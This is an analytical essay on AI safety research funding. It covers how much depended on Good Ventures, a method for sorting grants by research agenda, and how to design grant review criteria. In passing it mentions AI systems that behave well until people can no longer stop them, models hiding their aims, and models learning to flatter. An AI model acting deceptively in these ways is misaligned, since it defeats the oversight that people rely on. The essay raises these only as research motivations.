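### How much depended on Good Ventures

Most of the traceable money came from elsewhere. Tallinn funds SFF's grants, and *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, reports that he also gave the LTFF $675,000 through SFF in 2021. Christiano funded the AI Alignment Prize. Open Philanthropy gave the AI Alignment Awards $75,000, slightly more than the prizes cost.

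Open Philanthropy also ran its own contest in 2023, for essays that might change its mind about when advanced AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) reports 135 entries, and Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) records $225,000 for the six winners. The contest accepted arguments without experiments, but it rewarded forecasts and criticism, which are quite different from agent foundations research.

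The small funders' ties to Open Philanthropy were more through people than money. Christiano had been one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. In 2021, Asya Bergal chaired the LTFF and co-wrote Open Philanthropy's call for work on deep learning, which left out agent foundations. A theorist who applied to both the LTFF and Open Philanthropy would have faced some of the same judgement, though the LTFF's other managers could also support a grant.

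In June 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop supporting several smaller causes through Open Philanthropy. It continued to fund AI safety, but Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, was no longer eligible for this funding. The decision therefore affected the forum more than the researchers who publish on it, who could still apply for safety grants. LessWrong also became more dependent on Tallinn and small donors.

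Any effect on theorists' own grants is hard to detect, because the LTFF's acceptance rate had already halved by March 2024, three months before the decision, and Open Philanthropy had made its last general grant to MIRI four years earlier.

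## Where the money went: counting grants by research agenda

Adding up a funder's grants shows which research agendas it funded, including through grants that nobody has written about. Deciding which agenda a grant belongs to is much harder than adding up the amounts, because most public records don't list one.

### What the public records contain

A count of grants by research agenda can start with Coefficient Giving's grants database. When the funder was called Open Philanthropy, it listed each grant's title, recipient, broad focus area, amount and date. Its focus area for AI, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", includes both technical research and policy. One grant provided $593,540 for people preparing for careers in AI policy. Another gave Johns Hopkins University $55,000 for "Support for Jared Kaplan and Brice Ménard", a title that doesn't state the research subject. New grants may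 not appear in the database until some time after approval.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) starts from research agendas instead. For most, it lists some researchers, recent publications, funders and a rough number of full-time staff. The team spent only about two hours on each entry and didn't collect funding totals. They tried to include illegible research but admit that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems". Coefficient Giving funded the review.

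The first version also had errors. A commenter, apparently from AE Studio, complained that it listed three of the company's publications under titles that didn't exist and included a critique that didn't exist. Arb Research has since corrected the entry, but an auditor should still open the links.

The previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), did give dollar figures, though mainly for small agendas. It lists $700,050 of announced funding in 2023 and 2024 for Timaeus, and $74,000 for Simplex, which studies what a system must keep track of to predict the future. For evaluations, a far larger area, it gives only the estimate "Tens of millions?". Adding up its exact figures would therefore leave out most of the money.

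Other overviews are organised by funder. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts 2024 spending at $111.2 million, including $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy. A reader had earlier projected $189 million for 2024, partly by counting $30 million from AI companies and $20 million from a British government taskforce. *AI safety funder bulletin* is more useful to applicants because it describes what each funder looks for and how much it gives.

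Estimates of even one funder's spending in one year can vary a lot. In late 2024, an outside analyst counted $28 million of technical safety grants for that year in Open Philanthropy's database. Jake Mendel later gave the technical team's 2024 total as $40 million. The analyst's figure was too low partly because some grants weren't yet in the database. The $63.6 million figure probably includes work that Mendel's team didn't fund.

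| Record | What it gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's database | Title, recipient, broad area, amount, date | Agendas, rejected applications, some recent grants |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announcements | Recipient and amount | Agendas |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) reports | Recipient, amount, purpose and sometimes reasons | Grants whose recipients asked not to appear |
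| ARIA's list of theory projects | Project title, leader and whether it is still active | Amounts |
| Arb Research | Agendas, with funders and estimated staff for most | Nearly all amounts |
| *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* | Yearly totals for each funder | Totals by agenda |

### A rule for sorting grants

Two people who sort the same grants will get different results unless they agree on a rule first. This one has six steps:

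1. List every grant that the funder made in the chosen period. When combining funders, subtract money that one gave to another. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022, so adding their totals for that year would count some dollars twice.

2. Keep only technical research. Drop policy, training, forecasting and community building. Keep general support for an organisation if it mainly does technical research.

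3. Assign each grant to an agenda by looking at what the recipients published while they had the money. Use the title alone only if there is nothing else.

4. Decide who could judge the work. If ordinary machine-learning reviewers could, mark it legible to machine learning. If they couldn't but specialists in another established discipline could, mark it legible to that discipline. Mark it forum-native only if neither group could judge it and it first appeared on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.

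5. Code doubtful grants both ways, and report the range.

6. Report the money and the number of grants separately.

The order in step 4 matters because a forum post that reports a careful experiment would otherwise belong to two classes. The order keeps such posts out of the forum-native class, which makes the class narrower than the usual meaning of the term, so an auditor should say which meaning applies to a figure.

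Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is a doubtful case. Most machine-learning reviewers would struggle with much of it, but one of its 2025 papers is on regret bounds, which limit how much worse a learner does than the best strategy it could have followed. Specialists in learning theory routinely prove such bounds. The agenda is forum-native in origin, but its recent output is at least partly legible, so step 5 applies.

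Unpublished research doesn't fit any of the classes, so grants for it need their own. After MIRI stopped sharing new results by default in 2018, outsiders could no longer tell who would be able to judge those results. Without a separate class, an auditor will end up coding such grants by the organisation's reputation.

### Ten large grants from 2022

Open Philanthropy's AI entries for 2022 include 47 grants worth about $72 million. Step 2 excludes roughly half of that money. The largest excluded grant is $13.3 million for research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on trends in AI and their effects. Step 2 also excludes four grants totalling $5.1 million for the MATS training programme, although the programme has trained both experimenters and theorists.

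These are the ten largest entries left:

| Recipient or purpose | Amount | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Call for projects on deep learning | $14,459,002 | Legible to machine learning |
| Redwood Research, general support | $10,700,000 | Legible to machine learning |
| Center for AI Safety, general support | $5,160,000 | Legible to machine learning |
| Hofvarpnir Studios, computing for safety research | $1,443,540 | Legible to machine learning |
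| Alignment Research Center (ARC), general support | $1,250,000 | Doubtful: forum-native or legible |
| Collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI | $1,126,160 | Legible to machine learning |
| FAR AI, general support | $625,000 | Legible to machine learning |
| Northeastern University, interpretability | $562,128 | Legible to machine learning |
| FAR AI, misalignment in language models | $463,693 | Legible to machine learning |
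| Carnegie Mellon University, adversarial examples | $343,235 | Legible to machine learning |

ARC's grant is hard to classify because ARC published theory on the Alignment Forum but was also starting to test what language models could do. Depending on how that grant is classified, forum-native research received between 0% and 3.5% of the $36.1 million total, and between 0% and 10% of the ten grants.

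The three largest entries account for 84% of the money. The deep learning call is listed as one entry but covers 24 recipients, according to Good Ventures, which also gives a higher total for it, $16.6 million. Counting each recipient separately increases the sample from ten grants to 33 and lowers ARC's possible share of the number of grants from 10% to 3%.

This gap between the amount of money and the number of grants is common. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant as about $257,000 and its average as $1.67 million, because a few very large grants pull the average up. The LTFF's median is $25,000. Zhang's *May 2023 to March 2024* describes a $1,500 grant from that fund that paid for Joshua Clymer to rent computing power for a benchmark.

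Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant, made after Timaeus merged with Resolution, is at the other extreme. It and Clymer's each count as one grant, but it is worth more than 100,000 times as much. It also exceeds the whole field's estimated spending in 2024. Timaeus began with singular learning theory, so an auditor might code the $160 million as mathematics. If most of it pays for experiments, that one decision would badly distort the year's totals.

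Award dates in a database can also mislead. Good Ventures' five-year renewal for the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021 averages about $2.4 million a year, yet none of it appears in the 2022 sample. Spreading each grant over its length better measures what researchers had to spend each year, while the award date is better for studying the funder's decisions.

The analyst who found $28 million in 2024 grants, sorting them mostly by title, put 68% in evaluations and benchmarks. Grants for everything else had fallen by about 80% since 2022. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that many of the evaluation grants came from one call for proposals. 2022 was also an unusual year, since the deep learning call and the Redwood grant alone came to $25 million. So the fall probably reflects the timing of a few large decisions more than a lasting loss of interest in other research.

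Staff shortages also affected the totals. Peter Favaloro, a technical grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that his team had too few people to investigate grants and had struggled to hire more. When the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund. A low total for an agenda can therefore mean that staff disliked it, had no time to look at it or received no good proposals.

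### Whether MIRI's general support counts as research

Four well-documented Open Philanthropy grants from 2016 and 2017 provide an earlier comparison. Open Philanthropy gave $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI, $1.3 million to Percy Liang's group at Stanford, and $4.25 million to MIRI across two grants. MIRI received 38% of the money and half the grants.

Both MIRI grants were for general support, which also pays for administration and outreach. An auditor who counts only grants for named research projects would exclude them, and the forum-native share would fall to zero. Step 2 includes them because MIRI mainly did technical research at the time. But much of that research was mathematical logic, and Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers could check the proofs. If that research therefore counts as legible to another discipline, the forum-native share is zero, though 38%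 of the money still went to work outside ordinary machine learning.

The sample also leaves out Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, which Open Philanthropy made partly to gain a say in how OpenAI was run. Including that grant would cut MIRI's share from 38% to 10%.

The data are too thin to conclude from the difference between 38% in the early sample and at most 3.5% in 2022 that Open Philanthropy turned away from forum-native research. The early sample has only four grants, chosen because they are well documented, not because they were the largest. Between the two periods, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $10.4 million, mostly in 2020, so a comparison that used 2020 as the later year could easily show an increase.

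### Whether ARIA's £59 million counts as heterodox

ARIA's budget for Safeguarded AI is worth about $77 million at $1.30 to the pound, or $19 million a year assuming the programme spends it evenly over four years. The $111.2 million estimate for 2024 excludes ARIA, so adding this annual amount brings the total to about $130 million. ARIA would then account for 15% of the field's funding, and an auditor who classified the whole programme as heterodox would raise the heterodox share by up to 15 percentage points.

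But much of the programme is fairly conventional. ARIA has announced £40.6 million for verified cybersecurity software, the programme's tools, governance research and planning for the cancelled machine-learning award. If all of this comes out of the £59 million, at most about £18 million is left for everything else, including the theory projects and applications. Spread over four years, that is under 5% of the field's funding.

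Under step 4, most of the theory projects count as legible to established parts of mathematics and computer science. Kosoy's project is the doubtful case, and ARIA's list doesn't give the size of her grant. The £59 million should therefore be divided among at least three classes, with most of it outside the forum-native class.

### Whether AI companies belong in the total

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Conjecture together spent about $32 million a year on their safety teams, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplies the number of safety researchers by their average salary, then doubles the result to cover computing, offices and other costs. The doubling is a rough compromise, since total costs were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research.

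The estimate is old, and it depends heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" do what it calls iterative alignment, which means improving a model's behaviour by training it on judgements of its output. Most of them work in the teams that prepare companies' models for release. At an assumed salary of $300,000 each, the same method gives $300 million a year. Some safety researchers would call this work ordinary product development, because a model that users like may still be dangerous.

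If forum-native research received $10 million of the $111.2 million in 2024, its share was 9%. Adding $32 million of company spending, all of it on legible work, would lower that share to 7%. Adding $300 million instead would lower it to 2.4%.

A description of the field should include companies' spending, because companies compete for researchers and influence what students study, but an audit of a funder's choices should leave it out, because no grantmaker decided how to spend it. If companies hire 200 more experimenters next year and every foundation makes the same grants as before, the forum-native share of the field will fall even though no funder has changed its preferences.

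### Counting people instead of dollars

Staff numbers avoid some of these problems, because a theorist and an experimenter each count as one person even if the experimenter needs far more computing. Arb Research gives a range of full-time staff for most agendas. Adding up the lower ends and the upper ends separately gives a rough picture of three large groups:

| Group | Agendas | Estimated staff | Agendas with a named funder | Agendas that name Coefficient Giving |
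|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 12 | 361 to at least 690 | 12 | 8 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 384 to 934 | 12 | 6 |
| Theory | 9 | 14 to 73, without agent foundations | 2 | 1 |

Some researchers appear under several agendas, so the totals count them more than once. The theory total leaves out agent foundations, for which Arb Research names eight people but gives no estimate. Even with those eight added to the highest estimate for theory, the lowest estimate for evaluations is more than four times as large.

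The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) describes AI safety research in 2014 as split about evenly between MIRI's technical agenda and work on broad strategy at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. At the end of 2016, MIRI still had the largest research group, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million. Google DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each or fewer. MIRI therefore employed somewhere between half and two-thirds of the technical safety researchers at the four organisations.

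The share of people working on theory has clearly fallen since then, although more people probably work on it now than in 2016. The figures can't show how much of the fall in share was due to funders. Language models became far more capable over the same years, so experimenters had many more questions to study, and AI companies hired many of the people who wanted to study those questions.

### What the totals can be compared with

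These figures don't give a selection ratio because they exclude rejected applications. Funders don't appear to publish acceptance rates by research agenda. The LTFF's acceptance rates combine all the topics it funds, and the UK AI Security Institute gave no separate figures for theory and experiments in its Alignment Project.

Award totals can inform the field baseline, which compares a funder's grants with everyone else's. Arb Research lists Coefficient Giving or Open Philanthropy as a funder of 26 agendas, eight of which are types of evaluation. It lists SFF as a funder of eight agendas, including Kosoy's and one on the theory of how AI systems interact, and none of the eight are evaluations. On that evidence, Coefficient Giving's grants push the field towards evaluations, while SFF's push it away from them.

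But the lists of funders have gaps, so an agenda with no named funder may still be well funded. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* mentions an SFF grant for ARC Evals, a group that tested models. The Arb Research entry on agents that modify themselves lists a post by James Payor but names no funder, although SFF's evaluators recommended a grant for his research in the same year. The entry on reverse-engineering neural networks, one of the busiest areas in the field, doesn't name a funder either.

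The funders that do appear are better evidence. Kosoy's agenda has about three full-time researchers and four named funders: SFF, ARIA, the UK AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder, therefore supports at least one agenda that began on a forum, though the entry doesn't include the amount. Even a grant too small to change any of the totals above could pay for another researcher in a group of three.

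## Choosing criteria for a safety grant programme

Someone writing a call for AI safety research usually has to decide, before any proposals arrive, how strongly to prefer work that machine-learning reviewers can judge. Knowing that an agenda has few researchers isn't enough to decide this, because the agenda may not deserve more.

### Four reasons to prefer legible work

The case for legible work has four premises:

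1. Experiments correct errors.
2. Companies are building advanced AI with deep learning.
3. Those companies adopt what they can test.
4. Funders owe donors or taxpayers an account of how they spent the money.

A researcher who thinks a training method makes models more honest can test it and may learn within weeks that it doesn't, but may keep a mistaken definition of agency for years. Feedback also helps researchers choose what to do next. In *Why do you think this work has less value than solving philosophical problems in AI safety?*, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative explains to a critic that each short piece on AI scaling drew objections that led to the next one.

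However, experiments on today's models mostly correct errors about today's models. If a future AI behaves well only until people can no longer stop it, it could pass every earlier test. Defenders of experiments can rightly reply that errors in pure reasoning are even easier to miss, so an indirect check is better than none. But this only justifies asking applicants how they would find out they were wrong. A theorist can answer that too, for example by describing a counterexample that would disprove the theory.

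The second premise has held up well for a decade, though it could be partly self-fulfilling. A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a 2025 post by the computer engineer Wei Dai, worries that preparing for AI of the present kind makes companies more likely to build it. This probably overestimates the influence of safety grants, since companies choose their methods for commercial reasons and spend far more than funders. A better objection is that the premise concerns what researchers study, whereas legibility also depends on how they study it. For example, a proof about how training shapes neural networks satisfies the premise without any experiment. But the premise counts against agent foundations unless supporters of that research can explain which of its results would carry over to neural networks.

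Research that companies ignore won't make their systems safer. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris said in 2023 that he imagines a company close to deploying a transformative AI and asks what technical work he could do now to improve its safety plan. A measured result on a large model fits into such a plan more easily than a theorem about ideal reasoners. But companies may pay for such measurements anyway, because they improve their products. A funder can instead choose tests that companies have little reason to pay for, such as independent checks of their claims. Theorists can also aim to produce work that companies will use. One reader of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* works out how companies are most likely to attempt alignment and how that could go wrong, then tries to warn them clearly enough to prevent it.

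The fourth premise is the hardest for theorists to answer, but reviewers' scores are a less solid basis for an account than they look. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which differences between applications explained only 17% to 37% of the variation in individual reviewers' scores. At those rates, a funder needs six to 15 reviewers per application to reach what researchers usually call good reliability. None of these studies was about AI safety, but safety funders haven't shown that their reviewers agree any better.

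A public funder can also account for failures if it warns people to expect them. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) does this in 1000 Ideas, its programme for high-risk research. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026) found in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* that about a fifth of grantees said their original approach hadn't worked. Nearly two-thirds reported valuable insights even when the evidence didn't support their first hypotheses. But those scientists could tell when an idea had failed, and a donor can fairly refuse to pay for a theory whose failure nobody would notice.

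### The case for work that others will not fund

Legible research has more potential funders. Arb Research named funders for all the evaluation agendas it covered but for few of the theory agendas. Suppose another funder would support a good evaluation project 80% of the time and a theory project 10% of the time. The evaluation project would then need the grant 20% of the time and the theory project 90% of the time, so the two grants would do equal good if the theory project were worth about 22% as much as the evaluation project. This calculation overstates the advantage of funding theory, because the other funder would spend the money it saved on something else.

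This reasoning doesn't help if the theory project is worth nothing. One of Dai's critics suspects that many entries on any list of neglected problems "will have been neglected for good reason". Another commenter, who has given up a lot of income to work on neglected problems, asks how anyone can tell who is doing something worthwhile and who is wasting their time.

Current experiments may also be unable to address the hardest problems. Dai lists some candidates in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. One is that AI systems may need to be good at philosophy to help with safety research and avoid catastrophic mistakes later. A benchmark for this is hard to build because philosophers disagree about which answers are right.

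In a 2025 post, Dai goes further and argues that some legible work may do harm. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and officials understand it, so they are unlikely to allow an AI's release until someone has solved it. They may allow the release of an AI with an illegible problem because they don't see the danger. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to delay release and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that the most important task is to make illegible problems legible, which he considers almost as good as solving them.

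His argument depends on leaders waiting, and several readers doubt that they do. One points out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after a scandal in which xAI's chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". If companies release AI regardless, fixing a well-known problem makes the AI safer without hastening its release. Another critic argues that problems become easier to solve as they become legible, so the best time to work on a catastrophic risk may be shortly before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can demonstrate the problem on real models.

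John Wentworth, a judge of the AI Alignment Awards, worries less about lost time than about progress on legible problems making hidden ones worse. His main example is training a model on people's judgements of its answers, presumably because the model may learn to please people instead of being honest. According to Dai, Paul Christiano thinks researchers sometimes have to solve legible problems first, because aligning current models could teach them what they need to know to align much more capable ones.

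Dai calls a problem "legible" if leaders understand it, which someone writing criteria can confuse with whether reviewers can judge the research. An experiment that shows a model hiding its aims is easy for reviewers to judge, and it could also make an obscure problem obvious to a company's board. Dai's advice therefore supports some research that is easy to judge, but it gives much less support to another small improvement on a problem that everyone already recognises.

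### Which way faster progress cuts

Faster AI progress seems to be a reason to fund experiments over theory, because a theory that needs 20 years may come too late. But in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai thinks some problems probably can't be solved without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades. One is AI welfare, which may require an understanding of consciousness to solve. If he is right, a few grants to philosophers won't solve these problems in time, but the work they fund might show governments why a pause is worthwhile.

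Slow experiments are also less useful when models are replaced quickly. A team that spends three years studying one model's weaknesses may publish after everybody has stopped using it.

AI may also take over some of the research. One of Dai's critics argues that people needn't work now on problems that matter only once AI is extremely capable, because these can be left to trustworthy AI. This assumes that AI will be good at the kind of work these problems require. In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, Dai discusses whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence will lag behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science. If it does, experiments and proofs will become cheap first, while people will still have to decide which questions and definitions matter. Funders would then have less reason to pay people for experiments and proofs, the work that is easiest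 to check.

Faster AI progress is a good reason to make grants shorter and to distrust long plans of any kind. It is a reason to favour work that is easy to evaluate mainly when researchers can demonstrate and fix the problem before much more capable systems arrive.

### Five reviewers and two proposals

A funder also needs a rule for combining reviewers' opinions. In an invented example, five reviewers give each of two proposals a score out of 10, and the funder has money for only one.

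| Proposal | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 |
| Second | 10, 9, 6, 4, 3 | 6.4 |

Averaging the scores would fund the first proposal. A champion rule, which lets one enthusiastic reviewer get a proposal funded, would fund the second, because no reviewer is enthusiastic about the first. Dropping each proposal's highest and lowest scores before averaging still leaves the second unfunded, with an average of 6.3.

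The first proposal's lead is fragile. If the reviewer who gave the second proposal a 3 had given it a 7, it would have averaged 7.2 and won. If the funder picked five new reviewers at random from a large group with the same mixture of opinions, the second proposal would average more than 7 about 29% of the time. Luck matters more with smaller panels. With only two of the original reviewers, the second proposal could average anything from 3.5 to 9.5, depending on which two. Monmouth University warns its researchers that the NSF's move to fewer reviewers makes different opinions less likely to balance out.

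In *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018) used 227 funded biomedical applications to test whether disagreement among reviewers is a sign of hidden promise. Applications with better average scores led to more citations, and those with the best averages led to about twice the usual number. The amount of disagreement among reviewers did not predict citations.

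That seems to favour averaging, but the sample contained few, if any, proposals like the second one in the example. All 227 had won, mostly on their averages, and a proposal with one admirer and a poor average would normally have lost. The biggest disagreements arose when one reviewer gave a poor score to a proposal that the others liked.

Barnett and colleagues also suggest considering what the reviewers disagree about. Reviewers who dispute a project's methods may have noticed that it can't work, while disputes about its goals are more subjective, so a lone enthusiast is more likely to be right. If the reviewer who gave a 3 found a gap in the proof, the funder should side with that reviewer until the applicant fixes it. If the reviewer objected only to the lack of experiments, the 10 may be the better guide.

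A funder can look for proposals that reviewers disagree on before it ranks any. *Peer Review of Grant Applications* proposes using the spread of each proposal's scores to identify which ones reviewers need to discuss. The second proposal would stand out because its scores have a standard deviation of about 3, while the first proposal's scores are identical.

### Six ways to choose

| Method | Protects against | Costs | Signs of failure |
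|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging scores | One reviewer's whims or friendships | Proposals that divide reviewers | Winners all resemble those of the last round |
| Champion rule | One harsh reviewer or a cautious majority | Some money goes to one person's mistakes | Reviewers never use it, or use it on proposals that would have won anyway |
| Reserved share | Unorthodox work losing every direct comparison | Weak projects may win in a poor year | The main call stops funding unorthodox work, or the share goes to ordinary projects |
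| Separate panel | Reviewers who can't follow the argument | Conflicts of interest in a small field | The panel mainly funds its members' collaborators |
| Partial lottery | Favouritism and false precision in close decisions | Some useful judgement | Few unorthodox proposals reach the draw |
| Small first grants with a later test | Large losses on bad ideas | Insecure incomes and repeated applications | Everyone who passes has switched to benchmarks |

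Denmark's Villum Foundation uses a champion rule, which lets one reviewer back an idea that a panel seeking consensus might find "unripe, too risky and even naive" (Villum Foundation, *Villum Experiment 2025*, 2025). Three members of a 21-person panel rate each proposal without knowing who wrote it. Each panel member also has one decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund every proposal that receives one (Villum Foundation, *Villum Experiment selection process*, 2025). Staff and advisers look at CVs only afterwards, and they can disqualify an applicant but not change the ranking. Science|Business reported that a sizable proportion of the winners would have lost under a consensus system.

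The timing of the vote affects how well the rule works. *Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) explains that reviewers who vote before hearing their colleagues' opinions may waste the vote on a proposal that would have won anyway. If they vote after the discussion, they can avoid this but may not dare to contradict everyone else. Feliciani suggests asking champions to explain in writing why the panel would reject the proposal and why it should still win.

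It takes years to learn whether champions choose well, because each round produces only a few such grants. The NSF considered giving its reviewers "golden tickets" of this kind, but preferred to try them on research close to the market. An NSF official told Science|Business that in basic research it might take 15 to 20 years to see whether reviewers had used the tickets to pick better projects. As of October 2025, Feliciani could find no public report on the plan's progress.

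The 1000 Ideas programme reserves a share of funding by running as a separate scheme. In an evaluation that the Austrian Science Fund commissioned, Vingre and colleagues conclude that it has to stay separate. They argue that reviewers in an ordinary programme with larger grants would want more evidence that each project was feasible and would again choose more cautiously. A safety funder wouldn't need to reserve much. By the Long-Term Future Fund's estimate, 10% of a $10 million call would pay for about ten years of one theorist's work.

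A funder that sets up a separate panel of specialists shouldn't expect its members to agree. In 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders, Hesselberg and colleagues found, contrary to their prediction, that reviewers chosen for their expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members. A specialist panel also needs its own budget. If it competes with other panels on scores, its proposals may lose just because its members mark more strictly.

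Lotteries make most sense when reviewers can't separate the best proposals from the merely good ones. The Federation of American Scientists cites an NSF report in which nearly 70% of proposals were rated equally deserving, although only a third received money. The Federation also says that nearly a quarter of award decisions change when new experts review the same proposals. According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), surveys have found that most scientists with doctorates support some use of chance in funding.

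In 1000 Ideas, members of the fund's scientific board screen anonymous proposals, an international jury picks those worth funding, and a lottery decides among them. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* reports that applicants' past citations counted for less than under conventional funding, while signs of novelty in their earlier work counted for more. At the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany, a jury chooses 15 to 20 projects and a lottery chooses about as many again. Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial* says that a larger share of the money has gone to junior researchers since the lottery began.

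A lottery only helps proposals that score well enough to enter it. If the funder in the example requires an average score of at least 6, each proposal has a 50% chance, but if it requires 6.5, the second has none. Barnett and colleagues describe a version that gives proposals like the second a better chance. The funder first backs everything that reviewers agree is very good, then draws lots among proposals that divided the panel but received some high scores. A lottery also makes later evaluation easier, because only luck separates the winners from the losers in the draw.

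Small first grants limit the cost of a bad choice. 1000 Ideas pays €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years, and the Villum Foundation's Villum Experiment offers up to DKK 2 million (about €270,000) for the same period. A safety funder with $2 million could fund four $500,000 projects now, or give ten researchers $100,000 each for a year and then award $500,000 to each of the best two. The second plan tries more ideas, but it is only better if the funder can tell after a year which two to continue.

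The Austrian fund has spent €16.32 million on 1000 Ideas, and grantees have reported €47.5 million in later grants connected to their projects. Some of that money would probably have come anyway, because people who can win one competition can often win another. Later grants are also a poor test for theorists, since they measure whether more conventional funders have come to like the research. Open Philanthropy set MIRI a similar test in 2016 by asking for a case that was easier to evaluate. A fairer test would be whether the researcher has made the question more precise, or has persuaded a specialist who was doubtful at the start.

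A funder can combine these methods. If it broadly accepts the case for legible work but suspects it is missing something, it could average scores in its main call and reserve 10% of the round's budget for a separate panel. Each panel member could approve one proposal without the others' agreement, and the first grants could last a year. If the panel chose badly, the funder would lose a tenth of one round's budget.

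### Questions for a draft call

1. Why does the call ask for experiments? If the aim is to catch errors, would a counterexample or an outside check of a proof do as well?

2. Who else would pay for the projects most likely to win?

3. Which agenda would be the most serious loss if the call excluded it by accident? Ask someone who works on that agenda to fill in the first form.

4. Who among the reviewers could tell a good theory proposal from a bad one? If nobody could, how soon can the funder find someone?

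5. What would happen to a proposal that scored 10, 9, 6, 4 and 3? Would anyone ask the reviewers why they disagreed?

6. What might applicants change just to get through, and would the change improve their research?

7. Could a good applicant without a university post receive the money, or would the rules on hosts, overhead and payment prevent it?

8. What does a grantee have to show for renewal, and could a theorist show it without changing subject?

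9. Will staff classify every application when it arrives, including those they reject? Without that record, nobody can calculate a selection ratio later.

10. How will the funder learn whether its rule works? RoRI's *The experimental research funder's handbook* encourages funders to experiment on their own procedures. A cheap first step is to record which proposals averaging and a champion rule would each have chosen, fund a few from both lists, and compare the results several years later.
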